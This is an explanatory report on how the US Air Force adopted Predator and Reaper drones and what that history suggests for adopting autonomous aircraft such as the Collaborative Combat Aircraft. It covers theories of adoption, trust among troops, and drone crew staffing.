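# The US Air Force's adoption of Predator and Reaper drones as a guide to adopting autonomous weapons

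## How the Air Force came to fly armed drones

The MQ-1 Predator and the MQ-9 Reaper are slow, propeller-driven aircraft that carry cameras and missiles. A crew on the ground flies them, often from another continent. The US Air Force calls them remotely piloted aircraft (RPA), and most other people call them drones. General Atomics, a privately held Californian company, first flew the Predator in 1994 and later built the Reaper, a larger version that can also carry bombs. The Air Force flew Predators until 2018 and still flies Reapers.

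The Predator and Reaper are probably the closest large precedent for autonomous weapons, so people study them to forecast how armed forces will adopt such weapons. Fighter and bomber pilots ran the Air Force, yet it came to depend on an aircraft with no cockpit. Vincent (2019), in *Innovation, technology and security*, traces the Predator's path from the margins of American defence to routine use. Robert Kinney and David Rayman, two military officers writing for the Army War College's War Room, fear that the Air Force's attachment to piloted flight will hold back its use of artificial intelligence, as they believe it held back the Predator. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that people flew the Predator and decided when it fired.

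### How a mission works

Each mission needs a launch crew and a mission crew. The launch crew works at an airfield fairly near the battlefield and takes off using a direct radio link, which requires a clear line between antenna and aircraft. As Whittle recounts in *Predator's Big Safari* (2011), control passes to a satellite link once the aircraft is about 150 miles out. The mission crew, in the United States, then flies the aircraft for the rest of the patrol and hands it back for landing. The launch crew handles takeoff and landing because a command sent by satellite takes a second or more to show its effect on the pilot's screen. That delay matters little in cruising flight but a great deal just above a runway.

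The Air Force calls this arrangement remote split operations. In 2001 a consultant to Big Safari, the Air Force's office for fast, unconventional aircraft modification, devised a version that other experts insisted would never work. It sent the Predator's signal up to a satellite over Southwest Asia, down to an antenna in Europe and across the Atlantic by fibre-optic cable.

The mission crew consists of a pilot and a sensor operator, who sit side by side in a ground control station. The pilot flies the aircraft and releases its weapons. The sensor operator aims the camera and, during a strike, holds a laser spot on the target for the missile to follow. Intelligence analysts elsewhere watch the same video and report what they see, and commanders and troops on the ground can watch it too. Crews work in shifts, and when one aircraft runs low on fuel, another takes its place. The Air Force calls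 one such round-the-clock patrol over an area an orbit, and it measures its drone effort more in orbits than in aircraft.

The pilot seldom decides alone to fire. Permission normally comes from a commander with authority over the strike, or from a controller with the troops the aircraft is supporting. In *Consolidating the Revolution*, Deptula (2017), a retired Air Force general and an advocate of armed drones, adds that lawyers sometimes join the decision. He thinks these aircraft are new mainly because they combine the jobs of finding a target, fixing its exact position and attacking it. Separate aircraft used to do these jobs, which took many hours at best. A Predator crew could do all three in a few minutes, or watch for much longer and wait for a better moment.

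### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Remote control means that a person operates a machine from a distance. Automation means that a machine carries out a fixed task, such as landing, without a person working the controls. Autonomy means that a machine chooses among actions itself, within limits that people have set. In weapons, the disputed step is letting the machine select and attack targets. A single aircraft can combine all three, so it is useful to classify each task separately.

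Crews controlled nearly every important task on the Predator remotely. The Reaper has more automation, but the automation came late. In 2017 Deptula still listed landing among the functions that the armed services should automate. According to Deptula, the Air Force adopted the term "remotely piloted" because people had taken the older term, "unmanned aerial systems", to mean that the aircraft operated themselves.

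The Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is a semi-autonomous, uncrewed jet that the Air Force is buying to fight alongside its crewed fighters. In June 2026 the service ordered two designs into production, one from General Atomics and one from the newer firm Anduril. It plans for at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The CCA will be more autonomous than the Reaper because software will do much of the flying. How much more is uncertain, because the Air Force ordered the airframes before it had chosen the software. Companies were still competing that month to supply it, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* (2026).

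### From demonstration to Kosovo

The Predator first flew on 3 July 1994, as a demonstration under a Defense Department programme for producing new technology quickly. It weighed less than a small car, had a four-cylinder engine and cruised at 80 knots. A joint office led by the Navy ran the demonstration. In 1995 the aircraft deployed to Albania to watch the war in Bosnia. Kinney and Rayman point out that the Army, Navy and Marines supplied pilots for that deployment but the Air Force did not.

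By then the Air Force's chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, had become interested in the Predator. The service was retiring its last RF-4 reconnaissance jets, and Fogleman, who had escorted such jets over Vietnam, thought the Predator might partly fill the gap. The Army wanted the aircraft too, though Fogleman recalled that "they weren't passionate about it". He set up a Predator squadron in Nevada in July 1995, before anyone had given the Air Force the aircraft. In April 1996 Defense Secretary William Perry put the Air Force in charge of operating and maintaining the Predator, and left development and purchasing with the Navy.

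Those below Fogleman were less enthusiastic. According to an account by Whittle that Kinney and Rayman quote, the staff of Air Combat Command, which organizes, trains and equips the Air Force's fighter and drone units, responded with wisecracks and snorts when Navy officers briefed them. Fogleman still won control of the whole programme, with help from Representative Jerry Lewis of California. Kinney and Rayman date the transfer to 1 October 1997, and Whittle to 1998. Air Combat Command took over management, and Big Safari became responsible for buying and improving the aircraft.

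NATO's air war over Kosovo, from March to June 1999, showed that the Predator needed a better way to direct other aircraft to targets. Most allied aircraft stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid Serbian missiles. A Predator could go below the cloud and find a tank, but the controllers in Italy watching its video had to describe the tank's location by radio to a pilot who could not see the video. On 14 April the Air Force's acquisition office gave Big Safari three weeks to fit a laser designator, so that the Predator's sensor operator could mark a target for another aircraft to bomb. Engineers fitted a turret that the Navy was buying for its helicopters and flew the modified Predator over a Nevada range on 4 May, a day before the deadline. The nose gear collapsed on landing and wrecked the turret. Eight days later, with a replacement turret on the Predator, F-15E crews dropped four bombs on its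 laser spot and hit with three.

Air Combat Command would not take responsibility for operating the two modified aircraft. Big Safari therefore kept them on its own books, accepted financial liability for them and borrowed crews from the Predator squadrons. On 2 June a sensor operator tracked a Serbian military vehicle into a barn or garage and marked the building with a laser. An A-10 then dropped a 500-pound bomb on it. Serbia accepted peace terms the next day.

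After the aircraft came home, the command took off the laser turrets, put them in storage and refitted the old cameras, because the laser was not an official Predator requirement. General John Jumper had suggested the laser when he commanded US air forces in Europe. He was furious when he learned of the removal in February 2000, the month he took over Air Combat Command.

### Arming the Predator

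On 1 May 2000 Jumper's headquarters told the rest of the Air Force that the Predator was no longer just a reconnaissance aircraft and that "the next logical step" was to arm it. But in a dissertation published that June, Thomas Ehrhard, an Air Force colonel and a leading expert on unmanned aircraft, wrote that the Predator's long-term viability was still in question.

Choosing the weapon took some weeks. A general at the Air Force's armament centre in Florida wanted to use a new 250-pound bomb, but only one test example existed. Big Safari preferred the Hellfire, a 100-pound Army anti-tank missile that was available in thousands and already worked with the laser turret from Kosovo. Jumper chose the Hellfire on 21 June. On 13 July planners offered either a risky three-month programme or a safer nine-month one. Jumper found $3 million and told them to pursue both programmes.

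At first, nobody knew whether firing a missile would send such a light aircraft into a spin or burn its tail. Engineers calculated that the exhaust would clear the Predator quickly enough. They strengthened the wings and began weakening the spring that holds the missile on its rail, because at full strength it might have torn a wing off at launch. The Hellfire missile also needed new software because helicopter crews fired it from below 2,000 feet, while the Predator normally flew at about 15,000. Budget rules and an arms-control treaty delayed parts of the work until late December.

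Meanwhile, unarmed Predators were looking for Osama bin Laden, whose organisation, al-Qaeda, had bombed two American embassies in Africa in 1998. President Clinton's counterterrorism adviser, Richard Clarke, had pressed for the flights, and the CIA had resisted them, partly over cost. The flights began on 7 September 2000. A Big Safari team launched the aircraft from Uzbekistan, and a crew in a third country, more than 3,000 miles away, flew it over Afghanistan. On the first pass over a compound outside Kandahar, the camera showed a man analysts took to be bin Laden. They believed they saw him again on 28 September. The plan was for submarines to fire cruise missiles at him, but none was in position the second time.

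The armed version now had an obvious use. On 23 January 2001, the team fired a Hellfire from a Predator chained to a hilltop. It launched an inert missile in flight on 16 February and a live one on 21 February, and by the end of May it had fired from 15,000 feet. In tests against an adobe building, which the CIA paid for, the missile went through the wall and buried itself in the ground, and would probably not have killed anyone more than a short distance away.

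Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a Big Safari team was in Uzbekistan with three armed Predators. On 7 October, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a crew in a ground station in the CIA's car park in Virginia used a Predator to follow the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, from Kandahar to a compound in the countryside. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war, ordered the crew to fire. The missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, presumably bodyguards, but Omar survived.

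Whittle insists that the Air Force alone conceived and developed the armed Predator, and disputes accounts that the CIA went first. That seems right about the engineering. Whittle is more cautious about the source of the urgency, and traces it to the White House's hunt for bin Laden. Grissom, Lee and Mueller (2016) are harsher on the Air Force in *Innovation in the United States Air Force*, and consider the years before September 2001 a missed opportunity to develop ways to target individuals from the air.

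### Growth, pressure and retirement

Demand then rose faster than the Air Force could meet it. Before the war, the service had asked to buy six Predators in fiscal year 2002 to replace losses. It bought 16, and asked for 22 more the year after. In December 2001 Jumper, by then chief of staff, approved a requirement to fit every Predator with Hellfires. A soldier's request that winter led Big Safari to build a portable receiver that showed Predator video to troops on the ground, and orders soon followed. In March 2005 the Air Force announced plans for as many as 15 Predator squadrons.

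Robert Gates, who became Defense Secretary in December 2006, thought the pace was too slow. In a speech at Maxwell Air Force Base in Alabama on 21 April 2008, he complained that getting more surveillance aircraft to the wars had been "like pulling teeth" because people were stuck in old ways of doing business. On 5 June he announced that the Air Force's civilian head, Michael Wynne, and its chief of staff, General Michael Moseley, were leaving.

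The stated reason for firing Wynne and Moseley was the mishandling of nuclear weapons. In 2007 a bomber crew had unknowingly flown six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the United States, and an inquiry into a separate mistake, the shipment of missile fuses to Taiwan, had found a wider decline in standards. How much drones contributed to the firings is disputed. Grant (2020), in *Military Innovation in the Third Age of U.S. Unmanned Aviation, 1991–2015*, writes that "exasperated senior civilians" fired the two men and that the firing changed the adoption of drones. Wynne and Moseley had also fought Gates over how many F-22 fighters to buy. The Air Force had announced its 15 drone squadrons three years before the firings, so the firings probably did not start the expansion, though they may have sped it up.

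In April 2001 Pentagon planners expected the armed forces to own 290 unmanned aircraft by 2010. According to Deptula, they had more than 7,000 at the end of 2010. Most were small, but over 250 were armed Predators, Reapers and Gray Eagles (the Army's version of the Predator). Kinney and Rayman calculate that the number of orbits rose by 800 percent between 2007 and 2015. In 2015 the Air Force was short of crews and obtained a temporary cut from 65 orbits to 60.

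General Atomics delivered the 268th and last Predator in March 2011. The Air Force retired the Predator in March 2018 and gave its missions to the Reaper, which is faster and carries far more.

As of late 2026, the Reaper is out of production. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the US military had lost at least 45 in the war with Iran, about a quarter of the fleet. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF Wants MQ-9 Reaper Successor At A Fraction Of The Cost*, reports that the Air Force had 165 Reapers at the start of fiscal year 2026 and 135 in May, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Senators Want to Build Back MQ-9 Fleet by 2028* uses a starting figure of 182. In July the Air Force began a programme for a successor costing about $10 million an aircraft before sensors, compared with $30 million to $50 million for a fully equipped Reaper. It wants at least 180 of the new aircraft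 and does not expect any for about three years. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted in June to limit Reaper retirements and enlarge the fleet by 2028. In late September a proposal to halt the retirements was still before Congress, according to Stassis (2026) in *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest*.

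## What decided the pace of adoption, and what that predicts for autonomy

The Air Force flew Predators for about five years before it armed one, and it later struggled to find crews for all the drones that commanders wanted. Some researchers attribute this uneven pace to the culture of a service run by pilots. Others think the Air Force adopted drones once they were useful and had steady funding, or that it was slow because nobody was responsible for connecting its new aircraft to the government's most urgent problems. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different forecasts about autonomous weapons.

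### Culture and rivalry

Caitlin Lee, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, argued in 2019 that competing cultural norms explain the Air Force's "uneven and halting approach" to the Predator. Lee based this argument on a detailed history of that one programme. Lee treats military culture as a cause that evidence could confirm or rule out, whereas scholars often treat it as something to interpret.

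It matters that the norms competed, because a uniformly hostile Air Force would not have fought the Army and Navy for the Predator. Schneider (2023), in *Investing in Emerging Technologies*, uses an older description of the service by the analyst Carl Builder, who thought that it loved flight and modern technology and was insecure about its independence. On that description, the Air Force would like a drone's technology but dislike that it has no pilot on board.

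Schneider, of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, examines about a century of unmanned weapons, from torpedoes to cruise missiles. She finds that service identity best predicted which ones succeeded. Weapons that threatened a service's idea of itself were more likely to fail, and those without an advocate inside a service tended to stagnate. Overcoming these obstacles took a war, Congress or an influential individual.

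Rivalry between services could also speed adoption. The rocket scientist Theodore von Kármán recalled that airmen called missiles "pilotless aircraft" to keep the Army from getting them. Schneider argues that decades later the same wish to control missions led the Air Force to invest far more than the other services in remotely piloted aircraft, despite the power of its fighter pilots. General Fogleman's early bid for the Predator fits that argument.

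Schneider and Julia Macdonald, in their 2025 book *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, add two beliefs that they think shaped what the Pentagon bought. One is that military technology advances in sudden leaps, which reward whoever moves first. The other is that the American public will not tolerate casualties, so removing people from the battlefield solves a political problem.

This theory predicts that services will favour autonomous weapons that help the crewed aircraft and ships they prize, and will neglect the rest until an outsider or a rival service intervenes. But if a service's identity can lead it to resist a weapon and rivalry can lead it to adopt the same weapon, the theory can explain almost any outcome afterwards. Anyone using it to forecast has to say in advance whether another service wants the weapon.

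### Usefulness and steady money

Grant, an Air Force officer, compared ten drone programmes from 1991 to 2015, five in the Air Force and five in the Navy. He classed each as rejected, weakly adopted or strongly adopted. Weak adoption meant the service used the aircraft but kept its main tasks and identity, while strong adoption meant it reorganized its people and units around the aircraft. He used documents and a dozen interviews to test how well usefulness, institutions and culture explained these outcomes.

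Every adopted drone filled a gap that commanders recognized, used technology that was mature enough, and had consistent funding. When funding fell sharply for more than one year, officials changed what they wanted the aircraft to do. A service's culture affected how quickly and fully it adopted a drone, but seldom whether it did. Grant gives the most weight to institutional matters, such as budget priorities, personnel rules, and agreement among the service, Congress and industry, and only a crisis reliably overrode these.

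By his measure, the Air Force adopted the Reaper strongly but the Predator only weakly, even though the Predator flew a great deal. It rejected the X-45, an experimental stealth jet meant to attack defended targets. The X-45's planners aimed for level six on a ten-level scale of autonomy, at which a group of aircraft can revise its tactics together. Almost all the other drones in the study were at level three or below. But officials never agreed on what the X-45 was for, and in 2006 the Pentagon ended the joint programme that had absorbed it.

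Grant expects drones flown by a crew on the ground to fare badly in a serious war, because they depend on a radio signal that a capable enemy can jam. He also expects the services to adopt advanced drones weakly or not at all until people trust more autonomous ones. He admits that weighing the factors took judgement, and he left out the Army.

### No link to a national problem

In their RAND study, Grissom and colleagues examined six episodes between 1945 and 2001 in which the Air Force innovated or failed to. They found that it innovated when its leaders had identified a concrete operational problem and linked it to a national problem. After Vietnam, for example, it developed a new kind of campaign to defeat Soviet air defences. Lee was one of the study's three authors, so this explanation and the cultural one are not really from rival scholars.

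Air Force generals knew from the Balkans that they struggled to hit targets that soon moved, and that the Predator might help. The White House and the CIA, meanwhile, wanted a way to find and kill Osama bin Laden, but the Air Force had no mechanism for connecting the two problems. General Jumper later said of arming the aircraft, "We were doing this for the Air Force, not for anybody else." The original timetable would have produced a combat-ready version in 2004, but work sped up in the summer of 2000, just as the White House and CIA were asking for help.

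Grissom and colleagues think a better mechanism might have produced an armed Predator as early as 1998. This is hard to judge because some of the delays they list were outside the Air Force's control, such as the dispute between the CIA and the Pentagon over who would authorize a strike and who would pay. However, an earlier start would have left more time to resolve them.

The study also warns against looking to doctrine, the official written principles on how a force fights, for signs of change. The US Army usually marks an innovation with a new manual or a new type of brigade. The Air Force tends to first change how its units fly, and may never rewrite the manual. The study advises having leaders define the problems and preserving trials in which operators, engineers and crews playing the enemy work on a problem together. Two Air Force generals sponsored the study, and they probably welcomed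 its conclusion that the service innovates well when it has a clear problem to solve.

### Pilot culture or an unreliable aircraft

Robert Gates, the Defense Secretary who pushed hardest for more drones, blamed culture. He recalled that when he proposed developing drones jointly with the Air Force in 1992, as head of the CIA, he was told that people joined the service to fly aeroplanes. Houston Cantwell, a colonel who had flown both F-16s and Reapers, told Grant that drone crews paid small fines for calling the ground control station anything but a "cockpit".

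Air Combat Command's refusals are less clear-cut. In 1999 the commander of its Predator unit in Bosnia refused to fly the version with the laser designator because it lacked the standard technical manuals. Headquarters staff objected that nobody had budgeted for the laser. In the spring of 2000 the command turned down a request to fly unarmed Predators over Afghanistan for the CIA, citing technical risk. Jumper, the aircraft's main champion, led the command by then, so hostility to drones is unlikely to explain that refusal.

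The early Predator had serious faults. It could not climb above bad weather, its engine produced little power for the sensors, and it was loud. Over Afghanistan and Iraq, fighter pilots also had to fly around zones set aside for Predators, which delayed them on the way to urgent targets. Cantwell thought drones took about ten years to win credibility. Grant concludes that what people call cultural bias was often practical resistance to a poor design.

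He is probably right about the years before 2001, but his argument is weaker after 2006, when the Predator had proved itself in combat and commanders were asking for more. If reliability had been the only objection, Gates would not have had to offer the Air Force an extra $2 billion for 50 orbits. Pilots' pride is one other possible explanation. Another is that some officers considered the Predator a "one trick pony", useful only where nobody could shoot it down, and no one could tell them how long the wars would last.

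### Outsiders and insiders

Fogleman and Jumper, who did the most to bring the Predator into the Air Force and arm it, were both fighter pilots. Fogleman told Grant that rivalry with the Army was not his only motive, and that the 1991 Gulf War had shown him how little battlefield reconnaissance the Air Force could provide. Grant found that pilots became less attached to their own group's outlook as they rose in rank.

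But much of the demand came from outside the Air Force. In 1993 President Clinton was dismayed at how little his armed forces and intelligence agencies could tell him about events around Sarajevo, and the search for a solution led to the Predator. Lee notes that Congress routinely gave the Air Force extra money to buy more Predators. The attacks of September 2001 increased demand more than Clinton or Congress had. James Roche, then the Air Force's civilian head, told Schneider that there had been a lot of resistance to arming the Predator until "two buildings fell over".

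Outside pressure did not always work. In a defence law for 2001, Congress set a goal that a third of the aircraft for striking deep in enemy territory be unmanned. The X-45 was the sort of aircraft that might have met that goal, but the Air Force never adopted it. Outsiders seem to have been better at speeding up a drone that already worked and had a uniformed sponsor than at forcing the Air Force to adopt one without those advantages.

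Robert Coventry, reviewing the 2025 book in Studies in Intelligence (2026), the CIA's own journal, objects that Schneider and Macdonald say almost nothing about the agency, which pioneered long-range reconnaissance drones and used the Predator early. He argues that this leaves their theory about organizational culture untested on its most promising case. The objection is a good one, even if the journal had an interest in making it. But the agency's record would not obviously favour either side, because the CIA backed the Predator's predecessor in the early 1990s, then resisted sending the Predator to look for bin Laden in 2000.

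### Distrust among troops on the ground

The troops who direct air strikes from the ground offer a useful check on pilots' opinions of drones, because pilots might dislike drones out of fear for their jobs and these troops have no such motive. In a survey that Macdonald and Schneider reported in 2017, the troops saw drones as riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) distinguished confidence, the belief that an unmanned aircraft could do the job, from trust, the willingness to use one.

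An article on the website War on the Rocks quotes research in which respondents wanted pilots with "skin in the game". Some described drone crews as coffee-drinking gamers with no emotional connection to the troops below. If the finding is right, better aircraft will not remove all the distrust, because part of it comes from having no pilot who shares the danger.

Critics replied that the respondents may have had little experience with drones. Writers who had such experience said on War on the Rocks that controllers who worked with drone crews came to trust them. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepted that the research showed real limits in the drones of the time. But it rejected Macdonald and Schneider's suggestion that policymakers reconsider their commitment to unmanned aircraft, and predicted that troops would learn to trust drones.

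In a later experiment, service members read about a hypothetical war and rated, from one to five, their trust in a new weapon that used artificial intelligence. According to Brookings' *Trust but verify*, they could be sceptical, and their answers depended on technical performance, the kind of operation and the oversight in place. Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* gives the sample as nearly 100 responses, from people who were easy to reach and did not represent the armed forces as a whole. This limited evidence suggests that distrust of remote crews may carry over to software.

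### What to expect of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Grant extends the drone story to autonomy, Schneider extends it to cyber weapons, military networks and missiles, and Kinney and Rayman extend it to artificial intelligence. But Grant and the RAND team wrote before the CCA programme existed, and Schneider's chapter does not discuss it, so applying the story to the CCA is this report's inference.

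If service identity decides the pace of adoption, the CCA should do well, because it is meant to help crewed fighters and Air Combat Command is preparing it for service. The production orders of June 2026 fit this forecast. The CCA would run into trouble if it began to compete with new fighters for money. General Mike Holmes raised that possibility in 2020, when he led the command and publicly asked whether to replace all its F-16s with F-35s or start buying something else.

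Under Grant's explanation, the X-45 is a closer precedent for the CCA than the Predator is, because both the X-45 and the CCA are jets that depend on ambitious software. The CCA has a clearer job and firmer orders than the X-45 had. The main doubt is about its technology, especially the software, and Grant warns that mature components do not necessarily make a mature system. The Air Force could therefore end up using the fleet cautiously and changing little about how it fights, which Grant would call weak adoption.

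The RAND team would watch trials by operators. The Air Force has an Experimental Operations Unit for the CCA at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews worked out how to defeat Soviet air defences after Vietnam. On this view, how pilots there choose to use the aircraft will be better evidence than any official document on autonomy.

The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the armed services' drone efforts. An internal memo of 30 November 2026 sets a target of October 2027 for it to begin work, as DefenseScoop reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Schneider's history is discouraging, because joint programmes almost never kept enough support within the services to last. Her main exception is Cyber Command, the joint headquarters for operations in computer networks. In the years up to 2022 it oversaw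 only about $600 million of a $40 billion budget for cyber and information technology. It then won much wider control, with the help of Congress and a persuasive commander who stayed in the post for years. The new command's prospects probably depend on whether it gets similar control over spending. It could also lead services to invest more in their drones for fear of losing them to it.

### Objections to the comparison

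The most obvious objection to the comparison is that the Air Force never had to decide whether to let a Predator or Reaper choose a target. A Navy captain whom Grant interviewed thought that both officers and civilians would reject an armed drone that might attack without a person's final approval. The Predator's history doesn't show whether or how a service would overcome that resistance.

Another objection is that the drones flew mostly where nobody could shoot them down. In the war with Iran, where they could be shot down, Reaper losses were heavy. In their 2025 book, Schneider and Macdonald had already called the American drone arsenal "poorly suited" to a war like Ukraine's, which rewards cheap weapons that an army can afford to lose. The officers who doubted that the Predator would be much use against a capable enemy had a point, which complicates the usual story that the Air Force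 was wrong to hesitate and Gates was right to push. Still, their point did not help the troops who needed drones in Iraq and Afghanistan at the time.

The Predator is also only one aircraft in one service. Grant's Navy cases broaden the evidence a little. The Navy kept pursuing a stealthy carrier drone for years after the Air Force had given up on the X-45, then dropped the strike version too. But both services belong to the same rich country and share a Congress and many suppliers.

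The usual reply is that the comparison is about organizations more than machines, because a headquarters can refuse a weapon for lack of manuals or money whether a person or a program flies it. That seems a fair defence, but a software change might need approval from fewer offices than new equipment does. Putting a laser on the Predator meant buying and fitting equipment, which gave Air Combat Command several chances to say no. Once the Air Force owns the CCA, it could make the aircraft more autonomous by changing the software.

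## Whether taking the pilot out of the aircraft saves people

Much of the appeal of autonomous aircraft is that they might need fewer people. In 2010 the Air Force's chief scientist, Werner Dahm, told its leaders that people cost the service more than energy or upkeep, but that researchers had paid little attention to reducing the number it needed. His study, *Technology Horizons* (2010), concluded that much greater use of autonomy could reduce both staffing and costs. Dahm cautioned that engineers would first need new ways to certify that an autonomous system was trustworthy, because it can meet so many different situations that they can test only a tiny fraction of them. Developing those methods might take a decade or more.

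In *Keep MQ-9 Pilots Flying*, Jackson (2022) quotes a narrower forecast by the pilot and analyst Alex Biegalski that automation and artificial intelligence "will likely reduce the requirements for remote pilot manning".

The Air Force's experience with drones suggests instead that when flying becomes cheaper, commanders will ask for more of it. In a 2021 study, *Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, Todd Harrison of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that drones had added to the Air Force's workforce rather than replacing part of it. General Atomics, which makes the Reaper, helped pay for the study. The company would presumably have preferred a finding that its aircraft reduced the need for people, which makes this one more credible.

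Harrison's clearest example is the U-2, a crewed spy plane, and the Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone that does much the same job. The U-2 fleet kept flying 16,000 to 17,000 hours a year from 2010 to 2017, even as the Global Hawk fleet's hours grew to more than 32,000 a year. Predators and Reapers flew 385,000 hours in 2017, about six times as many as all the Air Force's crewed surveillance aircraft combined.

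Drones did need fewer people per flying hour than crewed aircraft. A Reaper's annual personnel costs were about the same as an F-22 fighter's, but at its peak it flew nearly 1,500 hours a year, while most crewed surveillance aircraft flew 400 to 800. Flying those hours with crewed aircraft would have taken far more people, though commanders might never have asked for so many hours if they had required that many people.

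### Too few crews

In fiscal year 2006 the Air Force maintained 12 drone orbits. The Pentagon expected the Predator to reach 21 by 2010, but commanders wanted more than that by 2007. The number of active-duty drone pilots rose from about 400 in 2008 to about 1,350 in 2013, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Actions Needed to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots* (2014). Even then the Air Force had only about 85 percent of the pilots it thought it needed for 65 orbits.

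The Air Force's standard was ten pilots per orbit. This was based on a 2008 staffing study that left out launches, landings and some administrative work, and officials told GAO that ten was probably too few. Squadrons actually had between 7 and 8.5 pilots per orbit, and sometimes six. The Air Force refused some requests for more flights because of the shortage, but the Pentagon's Joint Staff sometimes overruled it.

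The Air Force also worsened the shortage by taking instructors out of the training school to fly missions. One squadron flew about 19,600 hours in combat in 2013 and 940 in training.

Hiring did not end the shortage of crews. Between August 2015 and September 2019 the number of Predator and Reaper pilots rose from 908 to 1,320, but the number of funded pilot posts rose from 1,168 to 1,652. The shortfall fell only from 22 percent to 20 percent, according to GAO's *Air Force Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Aircrew Staffing and Support* (2020). Among sensor operators it grew from under 10 percent in 2016 to 28 percent. Some of the extra posts were meant to give crews regular breaks from combat, so the later shortage is partly due to a higher staffing target.

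### Long shifts, home life and killing

The Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine studied stress among drone crews in 2011 and 2013, using surveys and interviews. According to GAO's summary, more than 57 percent of respondents worked over 50 hours a week, and over half said that shift work caused them a moderate or large amount of stress. Respondents also commonly complained about administrative duties and not knowing when they could return to crewed aircraft.

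GAO then held ten focus groups with pilots at three bases. Pilots in seven groups said that constantly changing shifts disrupted their sleep. Some went back to daytime hours on their days off to see their families, then returned to work exhausted. The groups did not represent all drone pilots, but their complaints matched those in the medical studies. Most of these problems came from understaffing and scheduling, and crewed squadrons have some of them too. One pilot pointed out that every Air Force squadron works long hours.

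Living at home while fighting a war is a strain more specific to remote operations. Crews might help kill someone, or try to save troops under fire, and then drive home to families they could not tell about it. Pilots in all ten groups said that fighting while living at home harmed their quality of life. More staff would give them more time off, but they would still go from combat to home after each shift.

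The effect of killing at a distance is harder to isolate because the crews who carried out strikes also worked the bad shifts. The complaints in the medical studies suggest that ordinary working conditions caused much of the everyday stress, but a list of common complaints could miss serious harm to a minority. Still, pilots in eight of GAO's ten groups found it rewarding to contribute to combat operations.

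Air Force researchers told GAO that adding people to the squadrons would reduce stress more than anything else. The Air Force assigned mental-health staff to drone squadrons at three bases but kept the squadrons below its own staffing standard. Headquarters officials in charge of personnel and operations had not heard of the medical studies before GAO's review.

More autonomy would relieve this strain only if the Air Force didn't fill all the time saved with more work. A crew put in charge of several aircraft at once might face more strikes in a shift.

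### Drafted pilots, specialists and bonuses

At first the Air Force took drone pilots from its crewed aircraft for tours that were supposed to be temporary. It later extended the tours indefinitely, and some lasted more than six years instead of the normal three or four. In 2011 it permanently reclassified about 475 experienced pilots as drone pilots. Jackson, a drone pilot, thinks these forced moves help explain why many pilots of crewed aircraft look down on drones. If so, some of the hostility that people attribute to Air Force culture came from how the service staffed its drone squadrons.

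In 2010 the Air Force created 18X, a career field for officers who train from the start to fly drones. Their initial course cost about $65,000 per officer, compared with an average of $557,000 for the equivalent stage of ordinary pilot training. Recruitment was slow at first, and in 2013 only 110 officers joined against a target of 179. GAO found that in March 2016 pilots on loan from crewed aircraft still filled 37 percent of drone pilot posts. But by December 2019, 18X officers made up 64 percent of drone pilots, up from 18 percent six years earlier.

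The Air Force also offered pilots up to $35,000 a year to stay. In 2019, 53 percent of eligible 18X pilots accepted, compared with 75 percent of drone pilots who had previously flown crewed aircraft. These figures probably understate how many stayed, because some pilots turn down the money to keep their options open but stay anyway.

Bonuses may have worked better for sensor operators. The share who re-enlisted after their first term rose from 42 percent in 2017 to 64 percent in the first part of 2019, after the Air Force introduced new payments. But only about a hundred people a year were eligible, and senior sensor operators told GAO that the payments were too small to affect their decisions. Private contractors were offering experienced operators more than $100,000 a year.

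Drone pilots' promotion rates rose much faster than the Air Force expected. Military Times' *RPA pilots in demand but losing out* (2013) reported officials as saying that drone pilots might need two decades to catch up with other pilots. By 2019 GAO found that their promotion rates had caught up. Stars and Stripes' *Promotion rates improving for Air Force drone pilots, GAO says* notes that so few drone pilots were up for promotion that one or two promotions could change the rate. Drone pilots also had fewer of the non-flying posts that help officers advance.

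Officers who had flown only drones first became eligible in 2025 for command pilot, the highest pilot rating. The rating requires 15 years as a rated pilot and 3,000 flying hours, according to Nuzzi's Air Force article *18X hits major milestone*. The main obstacle was probably the 15 years, because a drone pilot can fly 1,500 hours in combat within four years. The first class of 18X officers, who train only on drones, began in 2010, so 2025 was about the earliest possible date.

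### Counting the people behind an orbit

Air Force officials have long wanted one pilot to oversee several aircraft. Colonel Brandon Baker, who directed the service's work on drone capabilities, expected a pilot to take charge of a fleet of small drones while people still decided on strikes, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*. The Mitchell Institute (2021), an air-power think tank, said the technology for controlling several Reapers from one ground station was mature. Kinney and Rayman, in War Room, quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who complained that cultural resistance in the Air Force had held the idea back.

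According to CSIS, one Predator or Reaper orbit uses four aircraft and about 108 people, with 49 in the mission unit and 59 in the launch unit. The mission unit includes ten pilots and ten sensor operators, and the launch unit has three of each. More than half of the 108 are maintainers.

The saving would come from having one crew supervise four aircraft on patrol at once, so the table below counts four orbits together. The middle column shows the staffing if the shared crew still needs ten pilots and ten sensor operators to cover every shift and nothing else changes. The last column also removes the launch crews, who would not be needed if the aircraft took off and landed automatically.

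| People behind four orbits | One crew per aircraft | One crew per four aircraft | Automatic take-off and landing as well |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mission pilots and sensor operators | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Launch pilots and sensor operators | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Maintainers and other unit staff | 328 | 328 | 328 |
| Total | 432 | 372 | 348 |
| Average per orbit | 108 | 93 | 87 |

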